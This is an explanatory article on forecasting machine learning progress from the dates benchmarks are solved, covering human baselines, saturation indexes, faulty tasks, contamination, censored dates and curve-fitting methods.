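# Forecasting machine learning progress from the dates on which benchmarks are solved

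## What the date of a solved benchmark can tell a forecaster

Researchers compare machine learning systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. A new benchmark is usually hard, but scores climb as systems improve, until one does so well that people in the field call the benchmark solved. If forecasters expected this to happen in 2028 and it happens in 2026, the field may be moving faster than they thought, and other things they expect of AI may come sooner too. That reasoning can go wrong in several ways, most of which have to do with what a benchmark is and how developers prepare a system for it.

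### Reading a score

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that supported a levelling rod and served as a reference point for heights. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine learning benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that a research community adopts as a shared basis for comparing models. A test dataset pairs inputs with the desired outputs, and developers are supposed to keep it out of their training data. The metric turns a system's answers into a numerical score, often the percentage of questions it got right.

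*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a well-known benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, but the answer is 76 because the list includes both ends. To test a language model (a program that predicts how a text continues), the examiner gives it the question and the four options, and counts the letter with the highest predicted probability as its answer.

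GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, scored 43.9%. The number means little by itself. Random guessing gives 25%. Untrained people whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited online got 34.5%, and they put expert level at about 89.8%. So GPT-3 had covered 18.9 of the 64.8 points between chance and expert level, or 29% of the way. Someone who knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would expect almost exactly the same score. (Systems have long since left these scores behind, but the way of reading them still holds.)

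Human baselines are less precise than they look. No group of experts took all of MMLU, so Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%. They used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile where an exam's results were available (about 87% for the US medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess elsewhere. Crowd workers without specialist expertise scored 34.5%. A forecast of when AI will reach "human level" on MMLU is therefore of little use unless the forecaster specifies which baseline they mean.

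A benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both score at chance or both score close to 100%, even if one is much stronger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the relation between ability and score as an S-curve, which is flat, then steep, then flat again. Models improve quickly enough that they spend little time on the steep part. Once the best models' scores crowd together near the ceiling, the benchmark is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rates 29 of 60 language benchmarks high or very high on an index of saturation. It treats saturation as separate from human level, since models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

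The "state of the art" is the best score any system has reached so far, and successive records can come from very different systems. In the paper that introduced MMLU, UnifiedQA had the best result, 48.9%, although GPT-3 was about sixteen times larger. Unlike GPT-3, UnifiedQA had received further training on other question-answering datasets.

### Three ways to prepare a system

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, sets out the options, all of which start from a model already trained on a very large body of general text.

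- **Fine-tuning.** Developers train the model further on examples of the particular task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. This changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.
- **Few-shot.** The examples go into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100, and the MMLU test uses at most five. The weights stay as they were.
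- **Zero-shot.** The model gets an instruction and no examples.

In English-to-French translation, fine-tuning means training the model further on a large set of sentence pairs. A few-shot prompt includes several pairs before the sentence to translate, and a zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the sentence.

The number of examples in the prompt affects a model's score. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On MMLU, it got about 37.7% with none and 43.9% with five or fewer. The date on which a model first reaches 70% on TriviaQA therefore depends on how many examples the rules allow.

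Fine-tuning usually produced higher scores than few-shot prompting in 2020, but Brown and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model can learn accidental regularities in a narrow set of training examples, so that its score exaggerates its ability at the underlying task. Few-shot scores are less prone to this problem. However, "few" refers only to the examples in the prompt, and the model may have seen many similar ones in its general training text. Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the prompt or recognised them from training.

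Some forecasting questions limit how much a system can practice, apparently for this reason. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* requires, among other things, a system to score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The same system must learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Without such limits, a developer could get much closer to meeting these requirements just by giving the system a large amount of practice.

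### Stating an expectation

A forecast of "2028" alone is not enough to learn from, because it doesn't show whether a solution in 2027 would be a mild surprise or a severe one. A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over the possible outcomes. Its median is the date with half the probability on each side, and its 90% interval leaves 5% of the probability before it and 5% after.

An illustrative forecast has a median of January 2028 and a 90% interval from January 2027 to January 2031. A solution in October 2027 would be early but ordinary. The forecaster gave less than a 5% chance to a solution by November 2026. Over many such forecasts, about nine in ten of the intervals should contain the true date; if far fewer do, the forecaster has been overconfident.

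Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, assessed his own forecasts this way. In July 2022 he forecast the best scores that any system would have reached by June 2023 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result landed at the 66th. Neither result should have surprised him much. He adds that most novices underestimate how wide their intervals need to be. A forecaster who makes this mistake when predicting dates will be too surprised by ordinary results.

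A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date on which AI reaches some stated level, generally well beyond present systems. At one point the forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) collectively gave a 25% chance to a date before 9 January 2026, 50% to one before 19 April 2027 and 75% to one before 5 June 2030. The level can also be economic. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an "Automated Coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One of the project's forecasters moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 over about three months. The project's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its timelines only slightly.

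Groups can give very different dates for the same milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) 2028, and the median member of the public 2037.

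### From a date to the pace of progress

The difference between when a forecaster expected a benchmark to be solved and when it was solved is evidence about how fast the field is moving. After an early solution, the forecaster should raise the estimate of the pace and expect related advances sooner. Many had reason to do this in 2022, when progress on MATH was what Steinhardt's talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) describes as "much faster than predicted". After a late solution, the forecaster should do the opposite. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, determines how large the revision should be. It is often smaller than the surprise suggests, since an early date can also mean that the benchmark was easier than it looked.

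Ajeya Cotra discusses one of her own forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). She works at METR, which measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes about half the time. On 14 January 2026 the longest measured horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours.

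Cotra forecast a level for a given date, but her forecast also implies dates for other levels. Steady growth from five hours in mid-January to 24 at the end of December means the horizon doubles roughly every five months and reaches 12 hours in late July. The actual result came about five months earlier. Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, and her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

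Such a conclusion is safe only if the date is well defined, the forecaster stated the expectation beforehand, and the benchmark is relevant to the ability the forecaster cares about.

The date is the weakest part of Cotra's case. METR's task suite contained few very long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The true figure could therefore mean almost no change since January, or that the model had already far exceeded her December median.

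Loose rules make a date just as unclear. The MATH record stood at 69.6% at Steinhardt's June 2023 deadline. Soon afterward, a paper reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. A reader asked whether this counted, since nothing in the Metaculus question excluded it. Another commenter replied that the question's designers had assumed no calculator, that the people who supplied the human scores had worked without one, and that a short script can try 1,000 candidate answers until one fits. A forecast could use either rule, but the two can give quite different dates for the same score. The Metaculus question about artificial general intelligence defines its date more precisely than most. It uses the date of the first public description of a system that later turns out to qualify, and if anyone disputes the case, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

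Nobody can check an expectation that was not written down beforehand. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have predicted MATH even worse than the forecasters he had hired, but he had no registered predictions to test this against. A year later he had formal forecasts from AI experts, which seemed better than the generalists' forecasts. He attributed part of the reversal to effort, since the earlier expert "forecasts" he had in mind came from hallway conversations. A forecaster can probably learn very little from a surprise measured against a remembered hunch.

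Whether a benchmark bears on the ability in question is the hardest of the three to establish. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that benchmarks which claim to measure progress towards something as broad as "language understanding" are specific and finite, and that people routinely draw conclusions from them that reach far beyond the tasks they contain. Disagreement on this point can matter more than disagreement about speed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that a person can expect benchmarks to be solved quickly and still hold long timelines, because they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for the real target. It identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median for artificial general intelligence was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A benchmark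 solved early should therefore move Lifland's timeline more than Erdil's.

Similarly, Cotra more than quadrupled her expected horizon for the end of 2026 but ended with the same 10% probability she had started with that AI would fully automate AI research by then. In between, other forecasters had told her that this probability seemed a bit high. Such research also takes judgement and creativity, which a suite of software tasks hardly tests.

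A forecaster first fixes the score and the rules that will count as a solution, and writes down a probability distribution for the date. When the benchmark is solved, the forecaster checks where the actual date lies in that distribution and revises the estimate of the pace of progress accordingly, giving more weight to a solution from few examples. The forecaster then combines the result with the dates on which other benchmarks were solved, allowing for how much the benchmarks overlap, and only after that uses the revised pace in a timeline forecast.

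## Deciding when a benchmark counts as solved

To date a solution, a forecaster has to decide what score counts, what test conditions apply, which event sets the date, and how to treat a system that saw the questions in training. Some of these choices move the date by a few days, while others move it by years or leave the benchmark with no usable date.

### The threshold

The choice of human baseline can move a benchmark's solution date by years. MMLU was already solved when it appeared in September 2020 if the baseline is its untrained test-takers. Models passed the estimated expert level only around 2024, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* by the benchmark tracker Codesota. The baseline also matters for an early OpenAI test of grade-school arithmetic. Children aged nine to 12 scored 60% on it and a model scored 55%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even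 you*, but OpenAI's researchers thought a bright middle-school student should get every problem right.

A round number such as 90% avoids the choice between groups of people, but it may be out of reach for reasons unrelated to AI, such as faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task describes a bug in an open-source Python project, and a model passes if its changes to the code pass a set of tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests call a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

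That makes 82 faulty tasks. If models can pass them only by luck, the ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the record at the time of the audit was 80.9%. To reach 90%, a model would have to pass at least 32 tasks whose tests reject correct work. A threshold of 90% of the sound tasks is a raw score of about 75%, and the record had reached 74.9% roughly six months before the audit.

OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a separate review by engineers flagged 249. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, above the ceiling implied by either count. On the engineers' count, only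 482 tasks are sound, but a score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 105 passes were on broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Broken tasks can therefore make a solution date earlier as well as later, and subtracting their share from 100% gives only a rough ceiling.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult original mathematics problems, the hardest of which make up Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that about a third of the problems had fatal errors. The corrected version of 12 June, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Within Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. A mathematician who solved every problem correctly could have been marked wrong on all 19 and scored 62%. So a 2025 forecast of "90% on Tier 4" probably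 couldn't have come true until Epoch changed the questions, and the forecaster has to decide whether the new set still counts.

### The rules of the test

The dispute over MATH could have included a third result besides the 69.6% without code and the 84.3% with it. The paper behind the lower score also reported a method that did about ten points better, but its training data broke the contest's rules. With a threshold of 75%, MATH was solved by June 2023 if that method counts, in August 2023 if it doesn't but code is allowed, and not yet if both are excluded. A sensible default is to give the system whatever the people in the human baseline had. That means no calculator on MATH, but many of the exams behind MMLU allow one.

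A rule about tools should cover web search too. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* compared many runs on FrontierMath and found that ChatGPT Agent, the only model with a search tool, had solved 14 problems that no other model had. The harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory, can matter even more. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

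A model's score also depends on how much computing it may use. Epoch gives each model up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per FrontierMath problem. The limit was 100,000 before November 2025, and Epoch raised it because models kept reaching it, according to the change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI's own FrontierMath results differ from Epoch's, possibly because OpenAI used a stronger harness or more computing, or because the results cover different subsets of the problems, according to the same page.

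A limit in dollars is easier to compare across models. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. If a system later solves 50%, that date will apply only to this budget, and a laboratory willing to spend ten times as much might reach 50% sooner.

Whether a benchmark counts as solved can depend solely on how many attempts must succeed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple prompts arranged in families of four. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% when one success per family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on all four prompts. With a 95% threshold, the benchmark was solved on the day it came out under the first two criteria and remains unsolved under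 the third.

Scores reported for the same benchmark can even come from different sets of questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, some with images, but Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, uses only the 2,158 text-only ones. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, people often mix scores from the full and text-only sets. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the leaderboard for another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, left out nine of 122 tasks for Claude Fable 5.2 because a fallback model had handled them. If a model scored 60% on the remaining 113 tasks, for example, counting the nine as failures would lower its score to 55.6%.

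### Which day to write down

OpenAI claimed a score of 98% on the corrected Tier 4 in *GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing the model to selected organisations. Nine days later the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reported that Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The dates of the developer's claim and the outside verdict are so close that it hardly matters which one is used.

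The choice of date can matter more when a laboratory keeps a model to itself for months, or when an outside tester gets to it late. The first credible public report is the best date for tracking what laboratories can do, even if the model hasn't been released, while the release date is better for tracking what users can do. An independent check makes a claim more credible, but its date partly reflects how busy the checker was.

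Independent checks can also understate a model's score. When Epoch tested Grok 4 in July 2025, requests failed on eight of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and Epoch generally marks such failures as wrong answers. Grok 4's recorded score was 2%, or one problem solved. If it had solved those eight as well, it would have scored 19%.

A solution date can also change after it has been recorded. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, regraded old answers to one, reran several models on the other and adjusted the scores. If a revision like this lifts an old model over the threshold, the solution date moves back to that model's release. A forecaster who records the benchmark's version number with the date can at least tell when this has happened.

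### Questions seen in training

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public code, which AI developers commonly use for training, so OpenAI checked for contamination in its audit. It had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task to try to elicit details that a model could give only if it had been trained on the task. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

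This proves exposure, but it doesn't show how many points exposure added. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't specify, and the model recalled it from a later version of the software in its written reasoning. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the record score rose over the previous six months. The inflation could be smaller than 6.2 points, because some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped on sound tasks.

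When a developer has seen only part of a benchmark, a forecaster can check whether its models do better on that part than on the rest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds out the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI has and 55% of the held-out problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% and 50%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. These results give no sign that access inflated the record, though the held-out problems may be easier and the sets are too small to reveal a modest advantage. Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, keeps a private set of questions for a similar comparison.

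### When the top scores run together

One could also do without a fixed threshold and ask whether the benchmark still separates the best models. Akhtar and colleagues measure this with their saturation index. They take the highest score, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅, both as fractions, on a benchmark with n questions. Then they calculate:

- SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n], an estimate of the noise in the gap between the two scores
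- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, the gap relative to the noise
- S = exp(−R²), the index, which is 1 if the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows

Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of the test set size n, rather than by n as in an ordinary standard error, so that a few very large test sets don't dominate their results.

Using the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to calculate the standard error greatly changes which benchmarks count as saturated. For example, suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 88%. With the square root, the standard error is 0.095, the gap between the two scores is 0.42 standard errors, and the saturation index S is 0.84, within the paper's "high" band of 0.7 to 0.9. With the full number of questions, the standard error is 0.021 and S is 0.03, which is in the "low"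 band. When the paper compared the two versions, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The order of the benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29 saturated ones out of 60.

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models have bunched together well below the ceiling and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The index can't make this distinction because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model always counts as being at the ceiling. In the illustrative benchmark, scores of 32% and 28% would give an index of 0.93, higher than the index for 92% and 88%. A forecaster who wants a solution date still has to look at the scores themselves.

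Their 60 benchmarks are all text-only, between one and 114 months old, and mostly ones that large developers report or researchers cite often. They tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate faster: public test data, English-only questions, questions not written by people, a closed format such as multiple choice, age and popularity, and questions built from templates. Age had some support, since 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Popularity added nothing once they allowed for age. Format and templates made no clear difference, and the multilingual benchmarks looked more durable mainly because they were younger. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Larger test sets also had lower indexes, but this is partly a result of the formula,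 since a larger n makes SE smaller.

The most prominent finding in the paper's conclusions is that hiding the test data gave no measurable protection against saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could have missed all but a very large effect. Saturation can also result from real improvement in the models, so hidden questions may well prevent memorisation without delaying saturation.

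### How long benchmarks last

The table counts a benchmark as solved when a model reaches 90%. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents its benchmark as the last closed-ended academic test of its kind that anyone should need, partly because models had passed 90% on MMLU. Both of its scores below are for text-only questions. The early score comes from Wikipedia's article on the benchmark and the later one from Artificial Analysis.

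| Benchmark | Launch | Early best score | Later score | Date for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9% (UnifiedQA) | Above 90% | Around 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | About 39% (GPT-4) | 96% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 at the latest |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% (GPT-4o) | 80.9% (February 2026) | No sound date; about a sixth of tasks faulty |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4% (o3-mini) | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5) | Not reached in these runs |
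| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 98% on the corrected set (GPT-6 Astra) | 3 September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) | No sound date; about 30% of tasks broken |

MMLU lasted about four years before it was solved, and FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted fourteen months. This is weak evidence that benchmarks are now solved three times as fast, because the sample has only six benchmarks and people chose them for their prominence. Some of the dates are also only limits on when a benchmark was solved, not exact dates.

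Statisticians call a date censored when they know only that it lies before, after or between certain points. An unsolved benchmark gives a lower bound. For example, the table shows only that the solve date for Humanity's Last Exam is later than the date of its 55.5% score. Leaving such benchmarks out makes the average time to solve a benchmark look too short. Suppose models solved three benchmarks after 12, 18 and 24 months, and two others are still unsolved after 30. The three solved benchmarks average 18 months, but the average for all five must be more than 22.8 months, because the last two will each take more than 30.

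Sometimes people stop using a benchmark before it is solved. OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) shows that by October 2026 the Artificial Analysis index used a test called HLE-Diamond. Scores on HLE-Diamond can't replace the missing scores on the original exam. This kind of censoring isn't random either, since people are most likely to abandon a benchmark when its scores have bunched up or its faults have been found.

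Solved benchmarks are hard to date because scores arrive only when someone tests a new model. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4, and Astra scored 98% on the corrected one. From those two scores alone, a forecaster would give the same date to 50% and to 90%, although models in development may have passed the two marks months apart. Forecasters should instead record an interval from the last test below the threshold to the first one above it. If the first model tested is already above the threshold, as on *Humanity's First Exam*, the launch date is only an upper bound on when the benchmark was solved.

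### A record sheet

A forecaster can fill in most of this sheet before the result arrives. The example is FrontierMath Tier 4.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | Tier 4, version 2 of 12 June 2026; 41 private problems |
| Threshold | 90%, which means 37 problems |
| Known faults | Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven from version 1 |
| Tools and harness | Python, in Epoch's standard harness |
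| Attempts and budget | One submission per problem; up to a million tokens |
| Event that fixes the date | First credible public report |
| Date, and who reported it | 3 September 2026, OpenAI |
| Outside confirmation | Epoch's verdict of saturation, by 12 September |
| Last reading below the threshold | 38%, GPT-5.4 Pro, on version 1 |
| Exposure to the questions | OpenAI has access to part of the set; compare with the held-out part |
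| Type of date | Interval, from the last reading below 90% to 3 September |
| Date under other reasonable rules | 12 September, if every problem must have been solved at least once |

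## Predicting when a benchmark will be solved

A forecaster who has filled in the record sheet still needs an expected date to compare the result with. The simplest method is to estimate it from how long earlier benchmarks took to be solved. More elaborate methods fit curves that relate scores to time, to the computing power used in training, or to results on other benchmarks.

### How long similar benchmarks lasted

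In the table above, FrontierMath Tier 4 took fourteen months to solve and MMLU took about four years, so a forecaster could guess that a new set of hard academic questions will take between one and four years, before any model has tried it.

With more cases, the guess can become a probability. In the invented example from the last section, three benchmarks were solved after 12, 18 and 24 months, and two were still unsolved after 30. Three of the five were solved within two years, which suggests a 60% chance that a new benchmark will be too. If the new one is still unsolved after its first year, the right comparison is with the four that lasted longer than 12 months. Two of those were solved by month 24, so its chance of being solved in its second year is 50%.

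Suppose we add a sixth benchmark that came out 15 months ago and is still unsolved. Counting it as unsolved at two years would be premature, and would lower the estimated chance of a solution within two years from 60% to 50%. Leaving it out would ignore the 15 months it has lasted. The Kaplan–Meier method, from medical statistics, counts each benchmark only for as long as it has been observed, so the sixth drops out of the count after 15 months. One of six benchmarks was solved at 12 months, one of the remaining four at 18, and one of the remaining three at 24. The chance of a benchmark remaining unsolved past all three points is 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3, or about 42%, which leaves a 58% chance of a solution within two years.

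The hard part is deciding which benchmarks are similar. A benchmark's first score is a poor guide to how long it will last, since MMLU started at 48.9% and lasted more than three times as long as Tier 4, which started at about 5%. Age is somewhat better. Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks are more saturated on average, but their sample probably misses many benchmarks that people abandoned early. Base rates are most useful when there are no scores yet or all scores are close to zero.

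### Fitting a curve to scores over time

Once a benchmark has two or more scores, one can extend the trend. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) fits a straight line, y = kt + d, and calls the slope k, the score gained per day, the "conquest rate". It uses the line only for the near future, which is sensible because a rising line eventually passes the maximum score. For example, the record on SWE-bench Pro rose about seven points a month to reach 80.3%, and at that rate it would pass 100% in less than three months.

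An S-curve avoids this problem. The usual one is the logistic curve, which becomes a straight line after a change of scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

Here p is the score as a fraction, t is time in years, a sets the starting level and b is the speed. For an illustrative benchmark with a record of 10% at first and 30% a year later, the calculation is:

- logit(10%) is −2.20 and logit(30%) is −0.85, so b is 1.35 a year.
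- logit(90%) is 2.20, which is 3.04 above the second reading.
- 3.04 / 1.35 gives about 2.3 years from the second reading to 90%.

If the first score had been 5%, b would be 2.10 and the wait would be only about 1.5 years. A five-point difference in one early score therefore moves the predicted date by almost ten months.

Chance alone can produce differences of that size. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score of 10% has a standard error of three points. If the second score stayed the same, a first score of 7% would give a forecast of 1.8 years, and a first score of 13% would give 2.9 years.

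Scores from the steep part of the curve are much safer to extrapolate from. If the record goes from 30% to 60% in a year, the forecast is that it will reach 90% about 1.4 years later. If the first score had been 25%, the wait would be 1.2 years, only three months shorter. A difference of a few points matters more near the bottom because it is a bigger step on the logit scale. Going from 5% to 10% is a step of 0.75, while going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.20.

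The basic formula also assumes that scores start at 0% and can reach 100%. When guessing gives a score c and the highest attainable score is m, the forecaster should replace p with (p − c) / (m − c). Suppose the record on a test with four options per question rises from 40% to 55% in a year. Without the correction, the formula predicts that the record will reach 90% in another 3.3 years. With c at 25%, it predicts 2.3 years, because much of the initial 40% came from guessing, so models have been improving faster than the raw scores suggest.

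A low ceiling has the opposite effect. If faulty questions cap the score at 85%, the benchmark that went from 10% to 30% will never reach 90%, and it will reach 80% after 2.4 years instead of 1.7. Early scores contain almost no information about the ceiling, so the forecaster has to audit the questions or guess.

On SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-4o scored 33% in August 2024, and the record a year later was 74.9%. A logistic curve through these two points reaches 80.9% in mid-October 2025 and 87.6% in late January 2026. In *SWE-bench Verified*, a table of self-reported scores on the AI tools directory There's AI For That, 80.9% appears on 24 November 2025 and 87.6% on 16 April 2026. The curve was therefore about five weeks early for the first score and eleven weeks early for the second.

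Its ceiling of 100% may be part of the reason, since 87.6% is already above the rough ceiling of 83.6% implied by OpenAI's audit.

More data doesn't necessarily settle which curve to use. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted the record scores on five benchmarks with a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve, which is a lopsided S that slows down earlier. The logistic curve fitted best on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the straight line on MATH and GSM8K (grade-school word problems), and the Gompertz curve on HumanEval (programming exercises). Each fit used only seven to ten points, and the logistic and Gompertz curves fitted almost equally well on all five benchmarks.

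The estimated ceilings were less believable than the fits. The estimate for HumanEval was 104%, which is impossible. The estimate for GPQA Diamond, based on data through December 2025, was 92%, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96%.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds model size to the logit equation:

logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg(t) + θx·g(t)

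Here q is a high percentile, such as the 98th, of the scores that models reach at a given size and date, rather than the record, so the result depends less on one exceptional model. The variable x is the logarithm of the number of parameters (the model's weights), and φ(t) is a smooth trend over time. The switch g(t) goes from 0 to 1 at a cutoff date, so θ measures whether size matters more or less after that date. This helps predict, for example, when a model of 13 billion parameters will reach 80%. It is less useful for predicting the overall record, because developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models.

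### From training loss to computing power

Since time itself doesn't improve models, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) estimates how much computing power, or compute, it would take to train a model that does nearly as well as possible. Finnveden started from the few-shot scores that Brown and colleagues had published for eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3. His method had five steps.

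1. Rescale each score with the formula (p − c) / (m − c), so that chance is 0 and the best possible score is 1. Where human scores were available, Finnveden set the maximum about five points above them. For translation he found no good data and guessed.
2. Average the benchmarks within each of 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and give each category equal weight. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, against a mean of about 4.5 per category, so its sudden improvement in the largest models would have dominated a plain average.
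3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Lower is better.
4. Fit a straight line and a sigmoid (another name for the logistic curve) to each category, and extend them to lower losses.
5. Convert those losses into compute with a scaling law, an empirical formula that links loss to model size and the amount of training data.

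Finnveden used loss rather than size in the third step because all eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens. That was far more than the small models needed, so they were unusually good for their size. A trend against size would therefore have understated how much a larger model gains when it gets the right amount of data. Using loss requires the extra assumption that two models with the same loss do equally well on the benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of data and the other is large and trained on little.

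Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the scaling law that Finnveden used, the compute needed grows as N to the power 1.74, so 10,000 times more compute is enough to train a model about 200 times larger. A second law from the same OpenAI paper contradicted this one above roughly a trillion parameters, and he chose the one that required more compute there.

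Performance on arithmetic and unscrambling letters stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose very quickly. Finnveden took this as some evidence that performance on a particular task can improve abruptly, but thought the jumps happened mainly because these tasks are narrow and easy once a model has learned the trick. Performance in the other categories mostly improved at similar rates.

He regarded the sigmoids as the better central guess, though he thought they were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. Near-optimal scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times more compute, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. If developers scaled up the same kind of model, he thought it more likely than not that they would reach such scores with 100,000 to a million times more compute, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Allowing for better software and possible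 shortages of training data, the cost might fall to $10–100 billion. Another five to ten years of hardware progress might reduce it to $1–10 billion.

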